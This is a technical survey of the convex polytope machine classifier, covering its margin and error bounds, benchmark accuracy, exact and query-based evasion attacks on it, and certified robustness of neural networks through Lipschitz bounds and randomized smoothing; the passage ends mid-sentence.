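The distance guarantee for the combination uses both sets of weights. Moving an input by a distance r changes f₋ by at most r times the length of its longest weight vector w_k, and the same holds for f₊. If those lengths are M₋ and M₊, a correctly classified input has an L2 margin of at least

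|f₋(x) − f₊(x)| / (M₋ + M₊)

For training points that satisfy the constraints, this is at least 2/(M₋ + M₊). If both longest weight vectors have length 1, this lower bound is 1, the same as for either polytope alone.

Training the second polytope can weaken the guarantee, though it doesn't always. For example, if the positive class is hard to enclose and M₊ is 9 while M₋ is 1, the guarantee falls to 0.2. The true margin may be much larger, because an attacker can rarely change both scores at their maximum rates by moving in one direction.

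### How the error bound depends on the number of faces

The norm penalty should also reduce errors on new inputs. The error bound that Kantchelian and colleagues proved depends on the number of faces, K, through the term A·ΣB_k/√m, where A is a constant, B_k limits the length of row k and m is the number of training points. The row lengths sum to at most √K·‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound therefore grows at most like √K when ‖W‖ stays the same, whereas the earlier bound for the AMM grows like K.

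With 60,000 training examples, 100 rows of length 1 and A = 1, the term that depends on the rows is already 0.41, far above the CPM's measured error rate of 0.0038 with a training set of that size.

Kantchelian and colleagues did not prove their conjecture that K can drop out of the bound. Their proof of the existing bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels, and bounds the complexity of the whole polytope by a sum with one term per face. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) explains why such sums can be too large. If two rows consist of one number each and share a length limit of 1, the possible pairs fill a disc. Treating the rows separately allows every pair in the surrounding square, including pairs that break the shared limit. Lei and colleagues used a different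 proof to obtain a bound for a standard multi-class SVM that grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. Like the convex polytope machine, that SVM takes the maximum of several linear scores under a joint norm limit, so the result is encouraging for the conjecture, though it concerns a different loss function.

A result about maxima of linear scores with constants comes closer. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, bound their Rademacher complexity by an expression proportional to

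√(ΣB_k²)·max B_k·√(log K·log³(m·max B_k)/m)

for inputs of length at most 1. If the sum of the squared limits stays fixed, K appears only in a logarithm. This falls short of the conjecture because the logarithm remains and the limits on the individual rows must be fixed in advance. The other logarithms are also costly. For 100 rows of length 1 and 60,000 examples, the logarithms multiply the result by about 78, so the expression exceeds the one from 2014 unless its unknown constant is much smaller.

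K probably can't disappear from the bound if each face has its own fixed limit, because the sum of squares then grows with each new face. In *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, Foster and Rakhlin (2019) prove a bound with a factor of √K for a broad family of functions that includes the maximum, and state that it cannot be improved except in its logarithmic factors. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for a limit on the total length ‖W‖, which the CPM's objective also penalises.

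### Accuracy and speed in 2014

In the 2014 paper, Kantchelian and colleagues presented the CPM as a fast general-purpose classifier. Their experiments measured accuracy and speed but included no evasion attacks. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a Berkeley thesis that includes the CPM among its defences, claims that the CPM's large margin should make such attacks less effective.

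They used four tasks.

- MNIST-2 is to distinguish handwritten 2s from all other digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- MNIST8m-2 is the same task with 8.1 million training images, produced by randomly deforming the originals.
- URL is to detect malicious web addresses, with 1.1 million training examples, as many test examples and more than 2.3 million features.
- RCV1-bin is to separate news articles on corporate and economic topics from those on government and markets. It has 20,242 training articles and 677,399 test articles, so it is a good test for overfitting.

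The comparison included the AMM and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. The CPM was the two-polytope version, with 10 to 100 faces and up to 32 million steps. Kantchelian and colleagues first chose the number of faces and steps to keep the running time reasonable, then selected λ with h = 0, and finally h, using examples held out from training. The errors below for the CPM and the AMM are means over five runs, and the times cover training and testing.

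| Method | MNIST-2 | MNIST8m-2 | URL | RCV1-bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM with entropy rule | 0.38%, 2 min | 0.30%, 4 min | 1.32%, 3 min | 2.82%, 2 min |
| CPM without it (h = 0) | 0.46%, 2 min | 0.35%, 4 min | 1.35%, 3 min | 3.69%, 2 min |
| Kernel SVM | 0.35%, 7 min | 0.43%, 2 days on 512 processors | unfinished after 2 weeks | 3.7%, 46 min |
| AMM | 2.83%, 1 min | 0.38%, 1 hour | 2.20%, 5 min | 15.40%, 1 min |

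The CPM was about as accurate as the kernel SVM on MNIST-2, where they differed by three test images, and more accurate on RCV1-bin. It also had a lower error on MNIST8m-2, but the kernel SVM's figure there comes from other researchers who had not tuned its parameters for the task.

The speed advantage is much clearer. Kantchelian and colleagues claim a gain of up to five orders of magnitude, which fits the MNIST8m-2 result in processor time. Two days on 512 processors is about 370,000 times the computing of four minutes on one core. In elapsed time, the CPM was 720 times faster.

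The AMM's high errors on MNIST-2 and RCV1-bin are weaker evidence about polytopes, because Kantchelian and colleagues could not get consistent results from it on these smaller training sets. They suspected that its pruning mechanism was the cause. On RCV1-bin, its error had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points over the five runs.

The entropy rule reduced the mean error on every task. Kantchelian and colleagues report statistically significant improvements of 31% on RCV1-bin and 21% on MNIST-2, but they divided the difference in error by the lower error. Relative to the error without the rule, the reductions are about 24% and 17%. On URL, the malicious web address task, the reduction was only 0.03 percentage points, about the same as the standard deviation without the rule, so this result provides little evidence that spreading the examples helps.

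A preliminary test on all ten digits used a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of digits and combined their predictions by voting. The CPM had an error of 1.61% on MNIST, against 1.47% for the kernel SVM, and took slightly longer. With the 8.1 million deformed images, its error was 1.03% after about two hours, while the published figure for a kernel SVM was 0.67% after eight days.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained the machine on MNIST8m-2 with different numbers of faces (K) and training steps (T), keeping C fixed and the entropy rule off. For every K above 1, the error fell as T grew, and after enough steps it also fell as K grew. They concluded that K can be chosen according to the computation available, without tuning it to prevent overfitting. But overfitting is unlikely with 8.1 million training images. A reviewer asked for the effect of K on the other data sets, but the published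 paper shows it only for MNIST8m-2. The low error on RCV1-bin, which has a smaller training set, gives their conclusion some support but doesn't show how the error there changes with K.

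## How well the convex polytope machine resisted evasion

Kantchelian's 2016 thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, claims that the CPM's large margin makes evasion less effective. It supports this claim with a test on handwritten digits, in which the CPM was about as hard to evade as a "classic neural network".

Kantchelian and colleagues described this test in a 2015 preprint of *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* and revised the paper for publication in 2016. They mainly studied ensembles of decision trees and used the CPM as one of several models for comparison. The measurements are dated, since both the models and the attacks are from 2015 and 2016.

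### The digit benchmark

The task was to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. The features are the brightness values of the 784 pixels, from 0 to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one model of each kind and picked 100 test images that every model labelled correctly. For each model and image, they looked for the smallest change that altered the label, measuring size separately by the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Training pushes the boundary away from the training points only, so measuring at test images shows whether the margin carries over to new inputs.

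The CPM was the version with two polytopes, one around each digit, each with 30 faces. It mislabelled 0.20% of the test images, or about four. One reason for including it was that a mixed-integer program can find the smallest change to an image that makes the CPM mislabel it. Some variables in such a program can take only whole-number values, and a solver can prove that no smaller change exists. The same method works for tree ensembles, where the whole-number variables record how each comparison in a tree turns out and which leaf the image reaches.

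This method did not apply to the neural network or the kernel SVM, so Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent on the score, or changed pixels one at a time for L0. These searches give only upper bounds on the smallest change needed for evasion. The table shows the results from the published version.

| Model | Evasion costs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPM, 30 faces per polytope | exact | very similar to the neural network |
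| Neural network, three hidden layers | upper bounds | very similar to the CPM |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | upper bounds | apparently the hardest to evade |
| Boosted trees and random forest | exact | the easiest to evade under all four distances |
| Logistic regression, L1 or L2 penalty | exact | easier to evade with the L1 penalty |

The measured difficulty of evasion is exact for the CPM but may be too high for the network. Their similar figures therefore suggest that the CPM was at least about as hard to evade as the network. The comparison between the CPM and the trees is the most reliable because both figures are exact. The trees also had lower figures than the network, but a better attack on the network could narrow or close that gap.

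The kernel SVM's first-place ranking is the least certain result. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is almost flat far from the training points, so an attacker can learn little from its slope. A weak search would therefore make the SVM look more robust than it is. Kantchelian and colleagues write only that it is "apparently" the hardest model to evade.

In the preprint, the solver hit its one-hour limit on every L2 problem for the CPM and the boosted trees, so those L2 figures are upper bounds too. The published version reports optimal solutions.

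Matching this network is a modest achievement. In the preprint, the network had hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units and no protection against evasion, and Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that hard-to-see changes fool ordinary networks. In the preprint's L0 results, the median evasion of the CPM changed about 15 of the 784 pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues judged that changing even 28 pixels, the length of the picture's diagonal, isn't enough to make a 2 look like a 6. By that standard, an attacker could usually make the CPM mislabel a digit that a person would still read correctly.

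### Why trees and sparse weights did badly

A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold, so a tiny change to a pixel just above the threshold can send the image down another branch and make the output jump. Boosting adds trees that correct the errors of earlier ones, which raises the score margins of the training images but does not keep the thresholds away from the pixel values. An image can therefore have a high score and still lie very close to the boundary. This probably explains why Kantchelian and colleagues found that "negligible" L1 or L2 changes were enough to evade the trees.

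The two logistic regressions are the only pair in the benchmark that differ only in their norm penalty, and the one with the L1 penalty was significantly easier to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty concentrates the weight on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels move the score a lot. This explanation fits L1 attacks but does not apply to L-infinity attacks, for which L1 is the matching penalty.

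### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make the boosted trees harder to evade by training them on altered images with the correct labels. In the preprint, they used a fast approximate attack to change up to 10 pixels in every training image, retrained the ensemble on the enlarged set, and repeated this 60 times, adding more than 700,000 images.

The first few rounds of retraining made the tree ensembles easier to evade. After all 60 rounds, the median number of pixels an attacker had to change had risen from 8 to 30, about twice the median for the convex polytope machine. The retrained ensembles also tended to make fewer errors on unaltered test images.

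The published version replaces retraining with a method called adversarial boosting, which attacks the ensemble while it is being built. Before adding each tree, the algorithm changes up to 28 pixels in every training image to lower the score margin as far as possible. It fits the next tree to the original and altered images together, then discards the altered ones. Over 1,000 rounds it generated more than 11 million altered images but never trained on more than 24,000 at once. To reach an acceptable error rate, the trees needed up to six levels of comparisons instead of four. The final ensemble was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

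In the thesis, Kantchelian describes the hardened trees as five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles and two times less susceptible than the CPM. These factors can hold only for L0. In both versions of the experiment, hardening made the boosted trees easier to evade under L1, L2 and L-infinity, where the ordinary trees were already easier to evade than the CPM. An L0 attack ignores the size of each pixel's change, so training against it does not push the ensemble's thresholds away from the pixel values.

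Kantchelian and colleagues conclude in the published version that the hardened trees are more robust than the kernel SVM under L0, but even this result is uncertain, because both figures are upper bounds and better attacks could reverse the order. The solver had not finished with the hardened ensemble after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best evasion it found within an hour. The preprint's median of 30 pixels is better evidence because the solver reached the optimum there, though it sometimes needed several hours for one image.

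### The missing control

The benchmark does not isolate the effect of the margin, because it does not include a second CPM with the same number of faces trained without the norm penalty. The thesis abstract lists only a neural network and tree ensembles as comparisons. The CPM's advantage over the trees could come from its wide margin or from its continuous score, which the neural network also has.

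In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues and by Tanay and Griffin, linear classifiers trained with a heavier norm penalty were harder to evade but less accurate. Training a similar series of CPMs with different penalties would show how much harder evasion becomes for a given loss of accuracy.

Kantchelian and colleagues tuned every model's settings directly on the test set, which makes the error rates look better than they would on new images. They accepted this because they wanted the best model of each kind and weren't comparing accuracies. Their choice to tune for the lowest error matters more for evasion. As with the norm-penalised SVM, the penalty that gives the lowest error may not be the one that best resists an attack. A CPM with a stronger penalty might have been harder to evade, and so might the network or the kernel SVM.

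The choice of images also favours large distances. The sample excluded any image that at least one model mislabelled, and such images tend to lie near a boundary. A hundred images are enough to estimate a typical margin but can easily miss rare weak points. If one input in 200 lies very close to the boundary, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 61% of the time. An attacker who can choose among many starting inputs would look for the ones closest to the boundary.

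Finally, the inputs were raw pixels, and Kantchelian and colleagues left attacks on practical security systems to future work. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence that a CPM makes spam or malware harder to disguise.

### Computing the exact evasion cost

Evading a CPM is an easy search problem when the features are continuous and the distance is convex, such as L1, L2 or L-infinity, even though the mixed-integer program makes it look hard.

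Let a_1, …, a_K be the scores of the faces around the negative class and b_1, …, b_K those of the faces around the positive class. The classifier labels an input positive if the largest a_k exceeds the largest b_j. An attacker who starts from a positive input x needs an input x' with

max over k of a_k(x') ≤ max over j of b_j(x')

This holds exactly when some single b_j(x') is at least as large as every a_k(x'). So one can fix j and solve

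minimise d(x, x') subject to b_j(x') ≥ a_k(x') for k = 1, …, K

Each constraint is linear, so this is a convex problem. Limits on the features, such as a maximum brightness, are also linear. Solving it once for each j and keeping the smallest result gives the exact evasion cost, using at most K convex programs. For a negative input, the a_k and b_j swap roles.

Suppose the faces around ordinary mail have the scores x1 and x2, and those around spam have the scores 1 − x1 and 1 − x2. For a spam message at (3, 4), the largest a_k is 4 and the largest b_j is −2, so the difference is 6.

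| Face fixed | Constraints | Nearest point | L2 distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_1 = 1 − x1 | x1 ≤ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | (0, 1) | 4.24 |
| b_2 = 1 − x2 | x2 ≤ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 4.30 |

The evasion cost is 4.24. The lower bound from the previous section, which divides the difference in scores by the sum of the lengths of the two longest weight vectors, is only 6/2 = 3.

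The benchmark's CPM would need 30 such programs per image, each with 784 variables and 30 constraints besides the brightness limits. These are small problems for a standard solver. The preprint's time-outs on L2 therefore came from the mixed-integer formulation, not the classifier.

A defender who uses a CPM on continuous features can always efficiently compute the exact smallest change that would let an input evade the classifier, even if the input arrives after training. A defender with a tree ensemble or a neural network can't always do this, and the benchmark doesn't measure this advantage. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same calculation to find her best evasion, so the defender has to rely on the size of the margin and not on evasions being hard to find.

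### Where evasion becomes NP-hard

Kantchelian and colleagues nevertheless describe evading such ensembles as NP-hard, citing *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013). Evasion cannot be NP-hard for continuous features with a convex distance unless P = NP, because the K convex programs solve that case efficiently. The hardness must come from other conditions, such as discrete features or a distance that counts changes.

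A small example shows how discrete features make the problem hard. Suppose a polytope around ordinary mail has three faces, and three binary features, x1, x2 and x3, record whether a message contains certain ordinary words. The faces have the scores 1 − x1 − x2, 1 − x2 − x3 and 1 − x1 − x3. A spam message with none of the words scores 1 on every face. To get it inside the polytope, the sender must add at least one of the two words in each face's score.

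Two words are enough here, but with many faces and thousands of words, finding the shortest list that contains at least one word for each face is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Leaving a single polytope is much easier because the attacker needs to cross only one face, and for each face she can change the features with the largest effect first.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied a related problem in which one change has to fool a set of separate classifiers. They found that convex optimisation can compute the best attack on a set of linear classifiers, but that the problem is NP-hard in general once the number of classifiers grows with the number of features. Similarly, a large number of faces would make the word example harder, but with only three, anyone can find the answer by inspection.

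The NP-hard case matters in practice because spam filters and malware detectors often use binary features. But NP-hardness describes only the worst case and offers the defender little protection. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver found the optimal L0 evasion of the CPM for every image in the benchmark. An attacker can also settle for an evasion that changes slightly more features than the optimal one.

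The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's effort, which she can get by letting the binary features take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem convex again. In the three-word example, the smallest fractional change sets each feature to 0.5, for a total L1 distance of 1.5. No whole-number change can be smaller, so the spammer must add at least two words, which is also the true minimum.

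### Attackers who can only see labels

Both the benchmark and the convex programs assume that the attacker knows the weights. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) asked how much worse the attacker does if she can only submit inputs and see their labels. Their results apply to any classifier with one convex class, which includes a single polytope but not the two-polytope CPM in the benchmark, because neither of its classes has to be convex.

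According to their theorem, the attacker can come within any chosen percentage of the smallest weighted L1 cost without reconstructing the boundary, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This is true whichever class is convex. The result extends Lowd and Meek's work on linear filters.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on whether she is trying to leave a convex region or enter one. With D features, leaving takes at most a small multiple of D queries in typical cases. For 784 features, the bound is just under 11,000 queries to come within 10% of the minimum change needed for evasion, if she initially knows that minimum only to within a factor of 1,000. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 784 queries. For entering a convex region, the bound is polynomial and grows like D⁵, leaving out logarithmic factors. For 784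 features, D⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, too many queries to be practical for a spammer.

A longer paper by the same group, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), extends the analysis to other distances. Entering a convex region still takes polynomially many queries under L2 and L-infinity. Leaving one can take exponentially many. Under L2, coming within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum requires at least

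((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With 784 features and a factor of two, this is about 10⁴⁹.

The L2 bound seems to favour enclosing the malicious class, whereas the geometry of distances favours enclosing the legitimate one. The bound is weaker than it looks because it covers all convex regions, including smooth ones, and a polytope with a few dozen faces may be much easier to explore. It also applies only to attackers seeking a nearly minimal change. With polynomially many queries, an attacker can always find a change within a factor slightly above √D (28 here) of the minimum. Secrecy could therefore make her move up to about 28 times as far, but it can't stop her from crossing the boundary.

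These theorems also assume that the classifier stays fixed and that the attacker knows the features and can query any point in the feature space, which may not hold for real attackers. Nelson and colleagues point out that a real query has to be an actual object, such as an email, and that constructing one with a given feature vector is generally difficult. They also mention that the classifier's answers may be noisy or only partly visible. These obstacles all raise the number of queries without changing the distance to the boundary.

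### Trees and piecewise-linear classifiers since 2016

The tree ensembles that did poorly in the benchmark were trained without regard to evasion. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) builds on later work that includes "robust" decision trees from 2019 and "evasion-aware" ones from 2020. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) cites programs, published between 2020 and 2024, that verify the robustness of trained ensembles.

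Recent measurements on security data partly match the digit benchmark. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports tests of boosted trees on phishing data against Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. The ordinary ensemble had a robustness index of 0.372, where higher is better. The experimenters then used the same attack to make altered examples equal to a quarter of the training set, added them to it, and retrained the ensemble. Its index rose to 0.755, close to the 0.769 of a random forest.

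As in 2016, retraining made boosted trees harder to evade, although the test used the same attack as the training. The random forest's score differs from the earlier result. On the digits, random forests and boosted trees were both at the bottom, so the ranking of the two depends on the data and the attack.

The same experiments show that a failed attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates the slope of the score from small changes to the input, the index was 0.977 before retraining and 0.928 afterwards. The index was high because the attack was weak: a tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds, so the estimated slope is usually zero and gives ZOO no direction for changing the input. The kernel SVM's apparent lead in the 2016 benchmark may have a similar cause.

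Like many neural networks, the CPM is piecewise linear. But in a network with several layers, the number of linear regions can grow exponentially, and solving one convex program for each soon becomes infeasible. For such networks, researchers have instead enclosed the set of outputs an attacker can reach in a convex polytope. If no point in the polytope changes the label, no permitted change to the input does either, so the method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the evasion cost but not its exact value.

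## Certified distances in neural networks

Enclosing the outputs an attacker can reach takes a separate calculation for every input and perturbation size. A method that needs less computation uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a linear score, this constant is ‖w‖_q, the divisor in the distance formula. For a network, dividing the score by an upper bound on the constant gives a certified radius, a proven lower bound on the distance an attacker must move the input to change its label.

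### From a score gap to a radius

A network for several classes computes one score per class, and the highest score gives the label. Suppose the network gives x the label y, and let m be the gap between its top two scores. Then f_y(x) − f_j(x) is at least m for every other class j. If each of these gaps has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a change δ lowers it by at most L·‖δ‖, so

f_y(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ m − L·‖δ‖

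The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m/L, so no perturbation smaller than m/L changes the label. For a gap of m = 2, the certified radius is 0.04 when L = 50 and 1 when L = 2. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither radius, because m and L both grow tenfold.

The bound L only needs to hold near x. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves that if it holds within a distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/L. For example, if L is only 4 for the first network within 0.3 of x, the certified radius rises from 0.04 to 0.3.

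Often L bounds the whole vector of scores instead of the gaps. In L2, the vector then moves by at most L·‖δ‖. An attacker closes a gap fastest by lowering one score and raising the other by the same amount a, which moves the vector by √2·a and shrinks the gap by 2a. The gap can therefore shrink by up to √2·L·‖δ‖, and the certified radius is

m / (√2·L)

For m = 2, this gives 0.028 with L = 50 and 0.71 with L = 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for inputs and scores measured in the same norm, where 2^(1/q) replaces √2. This factor is 2 for L-infinity and 1 for L1.

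A certificate of this kind guarantees that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. Benchmarks therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LiST* (2026) points out that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss a change that would succeed.

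### Bounding a network layer by layer

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to get by combining bounds for the network's components. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, collected rules for bounding the components of common image classifiers, measuring all distances in L2.

| Part of the network | Upper bound on its Lipschitz constant |
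|---|---|
| Linear layer or convolution | its spectral norm, the most it stretches any vector |
| ReLU, which sets negative values to zero | 1 |
| Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature | the largest scaling factor in absolute value |
| One part applied after another | the product of their constants |
| Two parts whose outputs are added | the sum of their constants |

The product of the layers' constants can be far too large, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer stretches some vector tenfold, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. For a gap of 2, the certified radius is then 0.02 instead of 2. Addition can also inflate the bound. Many image networks add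 a block's input to its output, so a block with a constant of 1 counts as 2, and ten such blocks in a row count as 1,024.

The bounds can be very high for large networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports values of about 52,500 to 195,600 for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. With these values, even a score gap of 10 would certify a radius of at most about 0.0002.

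Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the sources of the gap between certified distances and successful attacks in a small convolutional network for 28 × 28-pixel images. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, and the median successful attack had a size of 0.97. Most of the gap came from multiplying the layers' norms, which gave a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere in the network. Using the slope near each image instead would have gained a further factor of only 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between the guarantee and the smallest successful attack they found.

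### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues tightened the bound by including it in the training objective. The user chooses a target radius c. For each training image, the algorithm adds √2·c·L to every score except the correct class's, then computes the usual loss from the altered scores. The correct class still has the highest score only if its original lead exceeds √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius above c.

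Suppose the correct class scores 5, its rivals score 3 and 1, and c is 0.5. With L = 2, the algorithm adds 1.41 to each rival's score, giving 4.41 and 2.41, so the correct class still wins. With L = 4, it adds 2.83, and the first rival overtakes the correct class with 5.83. Training can correct this by widening the gap or reducing L, but scaling up all the scores doesn't help. The method extends the hinge loss that gives every point a separate budget, where e·‖w‖_q entered the loss in the same way as the amount added here.

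Estimating L during training adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch. The algorithm keeps a test vector for each linear layer, passes it through the layer and moves it towards the direction the layer stretches most. One such step per update is enough. The final certificate needs a true upper bound on L, which the defender has to compute more carefully.

On the small network, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median attack that defeated the ordinary network. The certificates also became much tighter, with a median ratio of 1.72 between the smallest attack found and the certified radius. But the advantage was specific to L2. A radius of 1.02 in L2 guarantees only 1.02/28 = 0.036 in L-infinity, whereas the method that encloses reachable outputs in a polytope had certified an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for over 94%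 of images with the same network, though it required much more computation.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' method lowered accuracy in a larger network trained on photographs of house numbers. They compared this network with one trained using plain weight decay, and attacked both with L2 perturbations of several sizes.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of size 0.2 | Attack of size 0.5 | Attack of size 1 |
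|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The accuracies under attack are only upper bounds on the robust accuracy. The median certified radius on the test images was only 0.029. With c = 0.1 and a small change to the design, the median rose to 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. A very large c makes the constant function optimal, because a network that gives every input the same label cannot be evaded.

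In this test, two earlier methods that limited the weights performed about as well as weight decay. One was slightly better against attacks of size 0.2, but both were slightly worse against the larger attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that these methods ignored batch normalisation, whose scaling factors can undo any limit on the weights before it.

### Networks with a built-in limit

A defender can also design every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product over all layers is at most 1 at any depth. The most useful layers have orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect any vector without changing its length. The mismatch in the two-layer example therefore cannot arise between these layers.

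Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain such layers.

- Training can penalise the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal and the limit is not strict.
- The network can compute its weights from unrestricted parameters by a formula that always yields a permitted matrix. For any square matrix A, for example, the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ is orthogonal. For two features, it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
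- The optimiser can start from orthogonal weights and move only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that every update respects the limit.

With the Lipschitz constant L fixed at 1, training only has to widen the score margin m, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. One common loss is max(0, √2·ε − m), where ε is the target radius. An SVM instead fixes the smallest score margin at 1 and shrinks the weights, which also increases the distance. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without a margin loss may have certificates that are valid but close to zero.

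In principle, the 1-Lipschitz limit allows any boundary between two classes, because the signed L2 distance to a boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score. If a network computed this distance exactly, its certified radius would equal the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that certain 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Training such a network is difficult, however, and according to *LiST*, the rigid constraint often prevents a network from producing the large gaps that certification needs.

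The method also excludes the attention layer, which is central to the transformers behind language models. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input itself, so its slope has no upper limit. Designers can replace it with a layer whose slope is bounded, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

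Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report that their network, LipNeXt, had the highest accuracies in their comparison of networks with deterministic L2 certificates. It uses the third method, updating orthogonal matrices directly. Instead of convolutions, which take a lot of computation to make orthogonal, it shifts some features to neighbouring positions. This let them train models with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million.

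The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The AOL network dates from 2022 and BRONet from 2025. The training data for some networks also included images from a generative model.

| Network | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | **49.0%** |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
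| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | **85.0%** | **73.2%** | **58.8%** | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated images | **92.7%** | **81.7%** | **68.6%** | **55.8%** |

The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an L2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness steps in one value or about 0.65 of a step in every value. A radius of 108/255 covers about two steps in every value. AOL shows the trade-off between accuracy and distance. It has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images but, among the networks without generated images, the highest accuracy at the largest radius.

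More training data improves certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, certified networks lose far more accuracy. The largest LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 36/255 labelled 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2%, only half a point above the 40.7% of BRONet with generated images. Another LipNeXt model, trained for a radius of 1, had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 41.0%, while ordinary ImageNet networks have long exceeded 75%.

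The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any base classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified L2 radius is

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this, too, is a score gap divided by a Lipschitz constant, because averaging over noise limits how steeply Ψ⁻¹ of each probability can change. The defender can only estimate the probabilities, so the certificate may be wrong with a small probability, which users typically keep below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues put the cost at thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image.

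*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster variant that replaces sampling with a calculation on a locally linearised network. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. A linearised network only approximates the real one, so the 76.1% figure is proven only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

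Certificates from Lipschitz bounds can also be wrong. The power method, a common algorithm for computing the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above. They also describe an audit of the reference code for one certified network. A model appeared to be certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than that figure allows. Rounding errors may also make a certificate wrong, because the theorems assume exact real numbers and computers work with limited precision.

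### Feature-convex networks

A spammer tries to get spam accepted and never tries to get ordinary mail blocked, so a filter needs certificates for only one class. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues designed a network for this situation in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023). In its simplest form, the network computes a convex score g(x) and labels x as malicious if g(x) > 0. The other inputs form a convex region, as they do for a polytope classifier, but here the boundary can be curved.

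The certificate follows from the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent planes. For any change δ,

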